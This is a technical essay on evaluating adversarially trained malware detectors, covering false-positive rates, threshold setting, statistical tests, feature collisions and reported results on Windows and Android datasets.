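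When two detectors miss the target FPR by different amounts, their detection rates are not directly comparable. Nguyen and colleagues combine detection rate and overshoot into one score by subtracting the relative overshoot from the detection rate. The trees that detected 88.1% at a target of 1% overshot it by 80.5%, so their score is only 0.08. Reporting the overshoot separately is clearer for a deployment decision. To find out whether adversarial training has reduced separation, one can repeat the test at several targets, plot each detector's detection rate against its realised FPR, and compare the curves at the same realised FPR.

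Their best-known result concerns ensembles, which average the scores of several models. On SOREL-20M, they put the expected detection rate of earlier methods at 0.69 for a realised FPR of 0.001%, and raised it to 0.80 by averaging five neural networks that differed only in their random seeds. Accuracy rose only from 98.56% to 98.81%. As in the normal example, a change that barely affects accuracy can greatly affect detection under a strict false-positive budget. Comparing an adversarially trained ensemble with a single baseline network would also be unfair, because the ensemble might perform better through averaging alone.

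Resetting a threshold frequently doesn't guarantee that it will meet its target. Herzog and colleagues tested ten Android malware classifiers, most of which used Drebin-style features, on 30 months of apps. They used a threshold to identify apps that were too uncertain to classify automatically, and reset it each month using the previous six months of scores. They aimed to refer 400 apps a month to analysts, or 11.7% of arrivals on average, but the average share referred ranged from 8.9% to 23.6%, depending on the classifier and the uncertainty measure. A threshold on the malware score differs from one on uncertainty, but it also depends on future scores resembling past ones.

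### How many legitimate programs the test needs

A detector that raises no false alarms on a test set can still have an FPR above zero. If its true FPR is *F*, the probability of no false alarms among *n* independent legitimate programs is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when *F* is about 3/*n*, so the 95% upper bound on the FPR after a test with no false alarms is about 3/*n*. Showing that the FPR is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 legitimate programs without a false alarm, and showing that it is below 0.001% takes about 300,000. The test set of Al-Dujaili and colleagues has about 3,800 legitimate files, so even a detector that flagged none of them could not be shown to have an FPR below about 0.08%.

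Most tests do produce some false alarms, and the precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many. These are 95% confidence intervals for a test on 100,000 legitimate programs:

| False alarms | Estimated FPR | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.00003% to 0.0056% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.005% to 0.018% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.081% to 0.122% |

Ten false alarms leave the true rate uncertain by almost a factor of four, while 100 determine it to within about a fifth. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' rule of thumb that a reported detection rate is unlikely to be accurate if the test set's size multiplied by the desired FPR is less than 100. At an FPR of 0.01%, that means a million legitimate programs. The 30,000 above are enough to set an upper limit on the rate when a detector raises no false alarms, but far too few to compare two detectors that each raise a handful.

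Some of Nguyen and colleagues' own results fall short of this rule. The trees that met the 0.01% target on EMBER2018 flagged eight of 100,000 legitimate files as malware. That count is compatible with a true FPR anywhere from 0.003% to 0.016%, so the true FPR may be above the target.

These calculations assume that the programs are independent. A hundred versions of one installer count as 100 files but provide little more information than one version would. Canale's result with the unfamiliar build tools shows how misleading a large but uniform test set can be.

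Testing on harder malware can reduce the number of files needed to show that one model detects malware better than another. Patel, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?*, say that reliably detecting an improvement in a strong model takes over 30 million ordinary files. They built tests in which the malware families (groups of related malware) differ from those in training. On the hardest of these, a decision-tree model's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 72.8%, which leaves much more room for a better model to show an advantage. But the FPR is measured only on legitimate programs, so a deployer still needs a great many of them.

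### Testing two detectors on the same files

McNemar's test compares two detectors using only the files on which they disagree, because the files on which they agree don't show which is better. Suppose both detectors scan 2,000 malware samples. The baseline finds 90 that the adversarially trained detector misses, and the adversarially trained detector finds 50 that the baseline misses. The baseline's detection rate is then 2 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 3.2 points. If the detectors were equally good, a difference this large would occur in fewer than one in 1,000 tests. If the counts were 490 and 450 instead, the difference would still be 2 points, but the interval would run from −1 to 5, and the difference could reasonably be due to chance. The same test works for false alarms on legitimate programs.

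McNemar's test treats the two trained models as fixed. Another training run with a different random seed might reverse the result, particularly at a low FPR, where a few high-scoring legitimate programs determine the threshold. The comparison should pair a baseline and an adversarially trained model in each run, reset both thresholds, and examine how the difference varies across runs. Patel and colleagues advise against ordinary t-tests for comparing models and recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether they mostly favour one model. It needs at least six pairs to reach significance at the 0.05 level, since five pairs that all favour the same detector give a two-sided p-value of 0.0625. Five runs are common in published work and still useful for showing the spread.

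### Practice since 2021

Papers now fairly often compare detectors at the same FPR, but they use different data to set the threshold. *RS-Del* (2023) set every detector to an FPR of 0.5%, using the test set in some experiments and a validation set in others. *SLIFER* (2024), which combines several detectors in a pipeline, set each competing model to the pipeline's validation FPR of 6.7%. That comparison is fair, but it gives little indication of how the detectors would perform in a deployment that allows an FPR of at most 0.1%. *SEED* (2026) compares detectors at 10%, 1% and 0.1% as new data arrives, which shows whether an advantage holds at a stricter limit.

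The newest large benchmark dataset is *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), built from 3.2 million files collected between September 2023 and December 2024. The main result is a detection rate of 94.48% at an FPR of 1%. The test set has 303,000 legitimate files, all from the 12 weeks after the training period, so there is little random variation in the FPR at that level. But Joyce and colleagues read the detection rate from the test set's ROC curve, so it doesn't show whether a threshold chosen in advance would have given an FPR of 1%. They also used one threshold for Windows, Linux, Android and PDF files, and the FPR may differ considerably between these formats. They say that many malware detection tasks need an FPR below 0.1%. The legitimate files in the test set would produce about 300 false alarms at 0.1%, enough for a good estimate, but only about three at 0.001%.

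*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 Windows detectors and sets most of them to an FPR of 1%. The exceptions are certifiable models, which guarantee their verdict against small changes to a file by taking a majority vote over many altered copies or pieces of it. *EXE-Bench* leaves these at whatever FPR the vote produces because adjusting the output might invalidate the guarantee, so it does not compare certifiable and ordinary models at the same FPR. At least some certifiable models could have been matched, since *RS-Del*, which votes over copies with randomly deleted bytes, matched FPRs by adjusting the threshold of the underlying model.

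### Errors and their direction

Common mistakes in evaluation tend to bias the results in predictable directions.

| Error | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| Reporting only accuracy or F1 | The cost of lost separation looks too small |
| Keeping the default threshold | A harmless shift in scores looks like a cost |
| Setting the threshold on the test set | Every detector appears to meet its target exactly |
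| Testing on half malware, half legitimate programs | Precision and F1 are too high, and extra false alarms hardly lower them |
| Using only legitimate files that no scanner flags | The FPR is too low |
| Leaving undetected malware among the legitimate files | The FPR is too high |
| Splitting the data at random instead of by time | The detection rate is too high and the FPR usually too low |

An increase in false positives lowers F1 less on a balanced test set than on one with mostly legitimate programs. If a detector has a detection rate of 90% and its FPR doubles from 1% to 2%, F1 falls from 94.2% to 93.8% on a test set that is half malware. With nine legitimate programs for each malicious one, F1 falls by four percentage points. If one program in a thousand is malicious, it falls from 15% to 8%.

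Labels are harder to correct. Researchers usually label files with VirusTotal, a service that runs dozens of antivirus scanners on each one. *EMBER2024* labels a file legitimate if no scanner flags it at least 30 days after its first appearance, and malicious if at least five unrelated scanners do. It discards everything in between. This makes the labels more reliable but removes many of the legitimate programs that most resemble malware. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) warns that detectors in real use will also encounter greyware, apps on the border between legitimate and malicious. If adversarial training adds false alarms mainly among such programs, a test without them will understate the increase.

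The re-scan also reduces the opposite error, in which malicious files are labelled legitimate. Joyce and colleagues found 6,315 malicious files that no scanner had detected at first. If such files remain in the legitimate set, a detector that correctly flags them appears to raise false alarms. At an FPR of 0.01%, one mislabelled file in 10,000 is enough to double the measured rate, so evaluators should examine the highest-scoring false alarms by hand.

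Measured performance also depends on the cut-off for malware, meaning how many scanners must flag an app before it is labelled malicious. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) tested five Android detectors, including Drebin, on two datasets covering 2014 to 2018. All five had consistently higher F1 on one dataset, although both followed the accepted rules on time order and the share of malware. The cut-off was 15 scanners in the easier dataset and four in the other, and a stricter cut-off may leave malware that is easier to detect. The datasets also differed in their app markets and in how they dated apps, so the cut-off is only part of the explanation.

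A random split lets a detector train on files from the same period as the test files, including their close relatives. Ponte and colleagues trained detectors on files from 2017 or earlier, then tested them at the same thresholds on a random sample and on files dated 2019 to 2022. The best model's F1 fell from 0.99 on the random sample to 0.78 on the later files. MalConv's fell from 0.99 to 0.52, so a random split alone would have made two very different detectors look equally good. Some of the decline may be due to the later files coming from a different collection.

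Even with a split by time, a detector can do well on one test period because the malware happens to resemble the training malware. Chow and colleagues call this temporal luck. Repeating the comparison with several cut-off dates shows whether the loss in clean performance from adversarial training is stable or depends on the period.

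## Why training against added features produces false positives

Legitimate apps have many features that malware rarely has. In *On Benign Features in Malware Detection*, Cao, Badihi and colleagues (2020) trained Drebin on 13,126 Android apps from 2016 and 2017. Of the 200 most frequent features, 59 were more common in legitimate apps. One API call, used for re-authenticating users, occurred in 50% of the legitimate apps and 2% of the malicious ones. Adding just that call to malware that Drebin had detected made it miss 127 of 4,404 samples.

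Suppose a call appears in 2% of malware and 50% of legitimate apps. If features were independent, the call's presence would multiply the odds that an app is malicious by 0.02 / 0.50, or 0.04. If the trainer adds the call to half of the malware that lacks it, the call occurs in 51% of the malware. The multiplier rises to about 1, and the call is no longer evidence that an app is legitimate. If the trainer adds it to all the malware, the multiplier is 2 and the call becomes a weak sign of malware. Legitimate apps that have the call and little other evidence in their favour now score above the threshold.

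The same training often helps the model catch more unaltered malware. Suppose eight legitimate programs and three malicious ones in the training data share one feature vector. A model that estimates the share of malware at that vector gets 27%, so at a threshold of 50% it misses the three malicious programs. If training moves ten altered malware samples to the same vector, the share rises to 13 of 21, or 62%. The model now catches the three malicious programs but also flags the eight legitimate ones. Even if the attack has moved the original three to other vectors, 10 of the remaining 18 samples are malware, so the model still flags any program with this vector.

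Al-Dujaili and colleagues give this explanation for their own results. Training with any of their four attack methods lowered the FNR, and training with three of them also raised the FPR. Training with the attack from Grosse and colleagues instead raised the FNR and lowered the FPR. Al-Dujaili and colleagues suggest that this attack raises the "legitimate" output without necessarily lowering the "malware" output. That can only be right if the attack works on the raw outputs, because the final probabilities sum to one. Either way, the results show that whether training raises or lowers each rate depends on the attack.

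The baseline would give the same verdicts on these programs at a threshold below 27%, so this part of the change is only a shift in operating point. The detector becomes worse at separating malware from benign programs when training makes it give no weight to a call that distinguished the two among unaltered programs.

### Collisions

Some error is unavoidable if an attacker can give malware exactly the same vector as a legitimate program. With feature addition, this is possible when the legitimate program has all of the malware's features and perhaps some others. Such a pair is called a collision. The detector's only input is the vector, so it must classify both programs the same way, either flagging the legitimate program or missing the altered malware.

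These six invented programs contain four collisions.

| Program | Sends SMS | Starts on boot | Reads device ID | Uses camera | Reads calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware M1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Malware M2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Malware M3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Legitimate L1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Legitimate L2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Legitimate L3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

M1 and M2 can each become L1 with two added features, and M3 can become L2 or L3 with one. All six vectors differ, so a detector could classify the unaltered programs without errors.

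The smallest number of errors under attack can be found from a graph with a point for each program and a line for each collision. At least one end of every line must be an error, either a legitimate program that the detector flags or malware that it misses in some altered form. The errors therefore form a vertex cover, which is a set of points that touches every line. L1 and M3 form a vertex cover here, and no single point touches all four lines, so any detector makes at least two errors.

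One detector makes only those two errors. It flags M3's original vector and every vector an attacker can reach from M1 or M2. It raises a false alarm on L1 and misses M3 only after an attacker has altered it. For any vertex cover, a detector can likewise flag every vector reachable from the malware outside the cover. It never flags a legitimate program outside the cover, because a collision between that program and the malware would be a line that the cover doesn't touch. The minimum number of errors therefore equals the size of the smallest vertex cover.

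A matching is a set of lines that share no points, such as M1–L1 and M3–L2. Each line in a matching requires a separate error, so no matching can be larger than a vertex cover. By the König–Egerváry theorem, the largest matching and the smallest cover are the same size when every line runs between two groups, here malware and legitimate programs. Standard algorithms find the largest matching quickly even for thousands of programs, so the minimum number of errors is easy to compute.

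### When false alarms cost more

Few deployments would weight the two kinds of error equally. Suppose a missed altered sample adds 1 to the loss and a false alarm adds *w*. Flagging L1 and missing altered versions of M3 gives a loss of *w* + 1, while missing altered versions of all three malware samples gives a loss of 3. The second choice has the lower loss if *w* is above 2. At *w* = 10, its loss is 3 instead of 11. The resulting detector recognises the three malware samples only in their original form, as a detector without adversarial training might.

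So collisions never force a detector to raise false alarms. They limit how much altered malware it can catch within a given false-positive budget:

| Legitimate programs it may flag | Malware it can catch in every altered form |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 3 |
| 1 | 2 of 3 |
| 2 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 3 |

The weights should also reflect the base rate. If one scanned file in a thousand is malicious and half the test set is malware, each legitimate program in the test set represents 999 times as many scanned files as each malware sample. The minimum-weight vertex cover is still easy to find, using a maximum-flow algorithm instead of plain matching.

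### The perturbation bound and the feature set

With a perturbation bound of 1, only M3's two collisions remain in the example, and the minimum number of errors is one. With a bound of 2, all four collisions are possible and the minimum is two. In general, a bound of *k* allows a collision if the legitimate program has all of the malware's features and at most *k* more, so raising the bound can add collisions but never removes any.

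As more additions are allowed, the number of reachable vectors grows much faster than the number of collisions. Adding one feature to a Windows program that has 60 of Al-Dujaili and colleagues' 22,761 features can produce 22,701 new vectors. Adding up to two can produce about 258 million, and adding up to 20 can produce about 5 × 10⁶⁸. Hardly any of these vectors belong to a real program.

If an attacker can add any number of features, a detector that catches a malware sample in every altered form must flag every feature vector that contains the sample's features, including the vector with every feature present. A monotone detector does this by design for any sample it flags. The requirement matters most for malware with very few visible features. Packed programs, which unpack their real code only when they run, often list just a few imports. Many other programs import the same functions,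 so catching one packed sample in every altered form can mean flagging thousands of legitimate programs. That sample still adds at most one to the minimum number of errors, because the detector can miss it instead. The number of legitimate programs that contain a malware sample's features can therefore be much larger than the number of unavoidable errors.

Coarser feature sets produce more collisions. The table gives the expected number of legitimate programs, out of 100,000, that contain all of a malware sample's features, assuming each program has each of those features independently with the probability at the top of the column.

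| Features in the malware | Probability 50% | Probability 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,125 | 59,049 |
| 10 | 98 | 34,868 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 12,158 |
| 60 | practically 0 | 180 |

Real features aren't independent, so these numbers only illustrate how strongly the result depends on how many features the malware has and how rare they are. Removing a feature from the representation can create collisions but can't eliminate any. A representation with 379 features, like RAMDA's, therefore risks more collisions than one with hundreds of thousands.

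### What the theory assumes

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved a general version of this limit. Pair each malware sample with a legitimate program so that as many pairs as possible are collisions, and let *C* be the share of pairs that are not. The lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve under attack is then

$$L^*=\frac{1-C}{2}$$

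In the example, two of the three pairs can be collisions, so *C* is 1/3 and *L*\* is also 1/3, or two errors among six programs.

The theorem covers every possible classifier, gives the two classes equal weight, and assumes that the attacker always finds the most damaging alteration. It also lets the attacker alter both classes, which would be a poor model of malware. With unlimited addition, any two programs can reach the vector in which every feature is present, so no detector could do better than guessing. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) defines the reachable vectors separately for each labelled example, so it can describe an attacker who alters only malware. It also allows a different weight for each example.

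Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, extends the result to a wider range of attacks, although his bound is not always achievable. He stresses that the limit comes from the geometry of the data and can be above zero even if a classifier makes no errors on unaltered examples. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, study problems with more than two classes. They also note that with only two classes, a classifier with fixed verdicts can do as well as one that randomises them. A malware detector therefore can't lower its minimum error rate by answering at random when programs collide. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends this work to other ways of measuring error.

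### Avoidable causes

In *PAD*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2023) trained several Android detectors on altered malware. They attribute the higher false-positive rate and lower F1 to altering only the malware, and say that class imbalance made both worse.

Altering only the malware in the training set can teach a model to treat the added features as evidence of malware. To resist the added re-authentication call, a detector only has to ignore it. But if the call occurs in all of the altered malware and half of the legitimate apps, the model learns to treat it as evidence of malware. The model can also learn to treat a high total number of common features this way, which puts large legitimate apps at risk of being flagged. No collision makes this error unavoidable, and different training settings may prevent it.

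The evidence on class imbalance is weaker. Li and colleagues used one dataset with far more legitimate apps than malware and one that was roughly balanced. Training with rFGSM raised the FPR by about three percentage points on both, but F1 fell by nine points on the imbalanced dataset and by less than one on the balanced one. Imbalance therefore explains much of the difference in F1 but isn't needed for the FPR to rise. A trainer can also create an imbalance by adding altered copies of the malware to the originals. Doubling the malware doubles the prior odds that a program is malicious, which adds about 0.69 to the log-odds of a well-calibrated model. Raising the threshold by the same amount cancels the effect.

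Some altered vectors don't belong to any possible program. In Drebin's representation, a call to a protected function also sets the feature for the permission it uses, but an attack in feature space may switch on the call without the permission. No legitimate app can have that vector, so labelling it malicious does no direct harm, but a model may extend the label to similar vectors that legitimate apps do have. Changing the actual program doesn't always preserve its behaviour. Li and colleagues altered 100 Drebin apps, of which 80 passed an automated test of their behaviour before the changes and 65 to 68 passed afterwards, depending on the attack. Some of these failures came from hiding existing calls, so they don't measure the risk of addition alone.

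A model with limited capacity may also make errors that a more flexible one could avoid. Consider four programs:

- one malware sample reads contacts and sends SMS;
- another records audio and uploads files;
- a legitimate app reads contacts, records audio and uses the calendar;
- another legitimate app sends SMS, uploads files and uses the calendar.

A linear detector can separate the malware from the legitimate apps by giving the calendar a weight of −2 and every other feature +1. Both malware samples then score 2 and both legitimate apps score 0. If the attacker adds the calendar to the malware, its scores also fall to 0. There are still no collisions, because each legitimate app lacks one feature of each malware sample. A detector that looks for either malicious combination of features therefore makes no errors, whatever the attacker adds.

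No linear detector can classify all four samples correctly. With the calendar added, the two malware samples together have the same features as the two legitimate apps together, so the two pairs' scores have the same total whatever the weights. If both malware samples score above the threshold, at least one legitimate app must too. A neural network with a hidden layer can represent the two combinations, but training isn't guaranteed to find them.

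### How much collisions explain

Exact collisions are probably rare in the full Drebin data, because a legitimate app must have every feature of a malware sample to collide with it. Many network addresses in Drebin are nearly unique to one app, and a malware sample with even one feature that no legitimate app has can't collide. Malicious apps also have more features on average than legitimate ones, which makes collisions less likely. This difference in feature counts may not hold as well for newer apps, since the average legitimate app in Cao and colleagues' data from 2016 to 2019 was about two to four times the size of the average malicious one in megabytes. Collisions are more likely among Windows import lists, because packed malware can have very few visible imports.

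If the limit is near zero but adversarial training still raises the FPR at a matched detection rate, collisions in the data can't explain the increase. Image classifiers show a similar gap. Dai and colleagues calculated that a classifier could label a standard set of handwritten digits without error at two attack strengths, but the best certifiable models they found had error rates of 27% and 44%. In a smaller test with three classes, larger networks helped only slightly against weak attacks and not at all against stronger ones, so limited capacity probably doesn't explain the whole gap, at least for images.

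However, a limit of zero shows only that some rule would classify the sample correctly. That rule might be a list of the malware samples and everything reachable from them, which could be useless against new malware, so better training may not eliminate the added false positives. For data with normally distributed classes, Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the error that remains after *n* training examples even with the best possible learning method. Part of the measured increase in false positives may therefore come from having too little data to learn a rule that is both robust and accurate.

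Rare features make this problem easy to overlook. A component name that occurs in only one malware sample prevents a collision for that sample but is little help in classifying others. An evaluator can run the matching algorithm on the full vectors, then again without the features that occur in fewer than, say, ten training programs. Al-Dujaili and colleagues' test set has only 14.4 million pairs of malware and legitimate files, so checking them all takes little compute. If the second run finds many more collisions than the first, the detector probably needs better features. If both runs find almost none, changing the training is more promising.

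Cao and colleagues' experiment suggests that a detector can rely much less on addable features without losing much clean performance. They shrank the values of features that were more common in legitimate apps, so that those features would have less influence in Drebin's linear model. Detection of unaltered malware fell only from 94% to 93%, and precision stayed at 99%. They then set each detector to a false-positive rate of 1% and added the features most common in legitimate apps to malware. The original Drebin's detection rate fell to 50% after 24 additions, while the modified version's stayed above 80% until 108. They didn't adapt the attack to the modified model, so an attacker who did might need fewer additions.

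The trade-off may be harder to avoid against attackers who copy whole legitimate apps. Li and colleagues tested a detector that combines a malware classifier with a second model for recognising altered programs. Their attacker produced up to 30 versions of each malware sample, each imitating a different legitimate app, and used one that evaded detection if any did. Giving altered malware more weight in training raised detection under this attack from 74% to 85%, but lowered F1 on unaltered apps from 90% to 78%. The attacker could also hide existing features, so the loss may be smaller with addition alone.

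## What experiments with adversarially trained detectors found

Most experiments that measured the false-positive rate found that adversarial training raised it, by roughly one to six percentage points. The trained detectors usually missed less unaltered malware too, but this improvement was mostly smaller than the rise in false positives. None of the experiments set thresholds to meet a chosen limit on false positives, so a published increase may come from a shift in the detector's scores, from the detector separating malware from benign programs less well, or from both. The increase seems to come mainly from shifted scores for Windows programs and one Android dataset, and from worse separation for the other Android dataset.

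### Windows programs described by their API calls

In 2018, Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained six networks on 22,800 Windows files. One was a baseline, four were trained with the team's own attack methods, and the sixth was trained with the method of Grosse and colleagues. Each network had three hidden layers of 300 neurons. The simulated attacker could only add API calls, and took 50 steps for each malware sample. The last column below gives each network's detection rate under whichever of five attacks lowered it most.

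| Training | False alarms, of 3,800 | Malware missed, of 3,800 | Altered malware detected, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 312 (8.2%) | 308 (8.1%) | 0.3% |
| dFGSM | 365 (9.6%) | 243 (6.4%) | 0.8% |
| rFGSM | 448 (11.8%) | 217 (5.7%) | 65.0% |
| BGA | 312 (8.2%) | 289 (7.6%) | 31.6% |
| BCA | 346 (9.1%) | 289 (7.6%) | 0.5% |
| Grosse method | 163 (4.3%) | 532 (14.0%) | 30.7% |

(The counts follow from rates published to one decimal place, so each may be off by about two files.)

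On clean data, the network trained with BGA has the same false-positive rate as the baseline and misses 19 fewer malware samples. That difference is well within what chance could produce, and each method has only one set of results, so it is safer to say that BGA did not measurably harm clean performance than that it improved it. BGA also gave limited protection, since the network still missed 68% of malware altered with the Grosse attack.

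Training with rFGSM gave the most robust network and the most false alarms. Compared with the baseline, it flagged 136 more legitimate files and found 91 more malware samples, while accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. Whether it is a worse detector depends on how much malware the baseline would find with its threshold set to allow the same 448 false alarms. This can't be determined from the results because Al-Dujaili and colleagues published no ROC curve. The same is true of the Grosse method, which shifted the operating point in the other direction, with about 150 fewer false alarms and 224 more missed malware samples.

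Even the baseline has too many false positives to deploy. In the illustrative service that scans a million files a day, its FPR of 8.2% would produce about 82,000 false alarms, compared with about 118,000 for the rFGSM network. The labels should have made the task fairly easy, because no VirusTotal scanner flagged the legitimate files and more than half flagged the malware. An error rate of 8% on such files suggests that a list of API calls describes a Windows program poorly, at least for a network of this kind. Adversarial training might degrade a more accurate baseline more than it did this one.

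Al-Dujaili and colleagues also estimated how many distinct malware vectors each network was trained on. The rFGSM network was trained on about four times as many as the baseline, and the BGA network on 3.5 times as many. Yet rFGSM training added false alarms and BGA training added none, so the number of altered versions doesn't determine the false alarms. How close the altered versions come to legitimate programs probably matters more, but this count doesn't measure that. Al-Dujaili and colleagues leave that question to future work.

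### Android apps

In later Android experiments, adversarial training again led to more false alarms and fewer misses, as in the 2018 results. The absolute increases in FPR are similar, but the baseline FPR on Drebin is so low that false alarms increase several-fold.

Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware*, trained networks on the 10,000 most frequent Drebin features. In the 2023 *PAD* study, Li and colleagues did the same with a narrower choice of Drebin features and with a second dataset, Malscan, whose apps date from 2011 to 2018. They tested three kinds of training:

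- rFGSM, adapted so that the attacker could also remove features;
- a mixture of three versions of PGD, where the model learns from whichever altered sample gives the highest loss;
- *PAD* itself, which trains the malware classifier together with a second model that recognises altered programs.

| Dataset and training | False alarms | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Drebin, 2020** | of about 8,440 | of 1,140 |
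| Baseline | 27 (0.32%) | 42 (3.68%) |
| Adversarial training | 150 (1.78%) | 37 (3.25%) |
| **Drebin, 2023** | of about 8,467 | of 1,100 |
| Baseline | 38 (0.45%) | 40 (3.64%) |
| rFGSM | 290 (3.43%) | 26 (2.36%) |
| Mixture of attacks | 263 (3.11%) | 19 (1.73%) |
| *PAD* | 200 (2.36%) | 27 (2.45%) |
| **Malscan, 2023** | of about 3,040 | of 3,100 |
| Baseline | 83 (2.73%) | 58 (1.87%) |
| rFGSM | 167 (5.49%) | 26 (0.84%) |
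| Mixture of attacks | 269 (8.84%) | 12 (0.39%) |
| *PAD* | 261 (8.58%) | 13 (0.42%) |

The counts are reconstructed from the published rates. For Malscan, the stated 20% test split would give only about 2,320 apps per class, but the paper elsewhere mentions 3,100 malicious test apps, which is consistent with the published error rates and F1 scores.

In a 2023 experiment on Drebin, a detector trained with rFGSM raised more than seven times as many false alarms and found 14 more malware samples. If one file in a thousand were malicious, precision would fall from about 18% to 3%. Each day, the illustrative service would get about 30,000 extra false alarms and 13 extra detections, or about 2,300 false alarms per extra detection. A security team that accepts 100 false alarms to avoid one missed infection would reject this trade unless it valued the added robustness highly.

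On Malscan, training on the mixture of attacks more than tripled false alarms. The baseline was already hard to use, since its precision at the same base rate would be only 3.5%, and this training would lower it to 1.1%.

The *PAD* paper's abstract correctly reports that its method lowers accuracy by at most 2.16 points. On Drebin, the loss was about 1.6 points, but *PAD* produced five times as many false positives as the baseline.

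These false-positive rates may be too low because of how the researchers chose the legitimate Drebin apps. In 2020, Li and colleagues rescanned 54,829 apps from the original legitimate set with VirusTotal. At least one scanner flagged 12,496 of them, mostly as adware or trojans, and the researchers removed them. The 2023 study also uses 42,333 legitimate apps that passed a new scan. Some of the removed apps were surely malicious, but others were probably greyware, so the tests may also understate how much adversarial training raises the false-positive rate.

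In both studies, the attacker simulated during training could remove features as well as add them. This attacker can reach more feature vectors than one that can only add features, so the model may have to flag more of the space around each malware sample. Training against additions alone might reduce clean accuracy less and cause fewer false positives, but neither study includes that comparison.

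### How much of the increase a threshold could undo

None of these papers gives the baseline's detection rate at the trained detector's FPR. It can be estimated roughly by assuming, as in the earlier example, that scores in both classes are normally distributed with the same variance, so that one operating point determines the ROC curve. The Windows baseline's FPR of 8.2% and detection rate of 91.9% imply that the class means are 2.79 standard deviations apart. At an FPR of 11.8%, the baseline's estimated detection rate is then 94.6%, compared with 94.3% for the rFGSM network.

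| Comparison | FPR after training | Detection after training | Estimated baseline detection at that FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, rFGSM | 11.8% | 94.3% | 94.6% |
| Windows, Grosse method | 4.3% | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| Malscan, rFGSM | 5.49% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Malscan, mixture | 8.84% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Drebin 2020, adversarial training | 1.78% | 96.8% | 99.2% |
| Drebin 2023, rFGSM | 3.43% | 97.6% | 99.5% |
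| Drebin 2023, mixture | 3.11% | 98.3% | 99.4% |

For Windows and Malscan, the trained detectors lie almost exactly on the baseline's estimated curve. Adversarial training seems to have had about the same effect on clean performance as lowering the baseline's threshold would. If so, raising the trained detectors' thresholds would remove both the extra false alarms and the extra detections. Their robustness at the higher thresholds is unknown.

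On Drebin, by contrast, the rFGSM network misses 26 of 1,100 malware samples at an FPR of 3.43%, compared with about five for the estimated baseline. Both Drebin studies show such a gap, with different networks and training methods, so it is probably not an accident of one training run.

The 99.5% figure is not very reliable. Some malware may be nearly indistinguishable from legitimate apps in these features, in which case the real curve would level off below that figure. But the baseline doesn't need to reach 99.5% to be better. In the 2020 test, it would only have to catch five of the 42 samples it missed while raising 123 more false alarms, which seems very likely. In the 2023 test, it would have to catch 14 of the 40 it missed while raising 252 more, which seems likely.

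It is unclear why adversarial training hurts performance more on Drebin than on Malscan. Class imbalance is one possible cause, since Drebin has almost eight legitimate apps per malicious one and Malscan has about one. But the datasets also differ in age and in how the apps were collected, so comparing the two can't isolate the cause.

The share of malware in each training batch can move a detector's operating point substantially, even without adversarial training. In the early Drebin networks of Grosse and colleagues, with two layers of 200 neurons, raising that share from 10% to 50% raised the FPR from 0.32% to 3.96% and cut the share of missed malware from 17.2% to 6.4%. This rise in FPR is slightly larger than the one rFGSM training caused in 2023, yet many papers mention the malware share only in passing.

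### What the extra false alarms bought

Every study that trained against fresh attacks throughout found large robustness gains, but the gains depend heavily on the test. In 2018, the rFGSM network detected at least 93% of the malware altered by each of the four attacks from Al-Dujaili and colleagues, but 65% of the malware altered by the Grosse attack.

The 2023 results don't support this. In *PAD*, the rFGSM-trained network detected 48% of the Drebin malware and 9% of the Malscan malware altered by BCA, which adds one feature at a time. BCA was a mild test in the 2018 experiment, where the undefended baseline still detected 58% of the altered malware, whereas the baselines in *PAD* detected none. The later attack ran for up to 100 steps instead of 50, and the features and networks were also different. A deployer shouldn't rely on the 2018 robustness figures without repeating the attack at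 greater strength.

More robust detectors did not always raise more false alarms. On Drebin in 2023, the network trained on the mixture detected 88% of malware altered with BCA, compared with 48% for rFGSM training, and had fewer false alarms and fewer misses on unaltered apps. On Malscan, the mixture raised detection under BCA from 9% to 77% but added about 100 false alarms to rFGSM's 167. The results on unaltered apps may be slightly optimistic, because Li and colleagues used the test sets to choose how much weight to give altered samples in the mixture's training. They chose a low weight because a high one had reduced accuracy on those sets.

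*PAD* did better still under BCA, with detection rates of 93% on Drebin and 89% on Malscan. These figures include altered malware that only the second model flagged. When that model flags a program and the malware classifier doesn't, the verdict is "not sure" and someone has to analyse the program further. In the robustness tests, the second model's threshold was set so that 5% of the validation apps exceeded it. The FPR of 2.36% on Drebin is for the malware classifier alone, so it excludes the "not sure" verdicts.

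The number of legitimate apps among the referrals could matter more than the FPR. If 1% of legitimate programs were labelled "not sure", the illustrative service would have 9,990 more files to examine every day. Li and colleagues don't publish the count, but the true share may be lower, since they suggest that the second model is more suspicious of ordinary malware than of legitimate apps.

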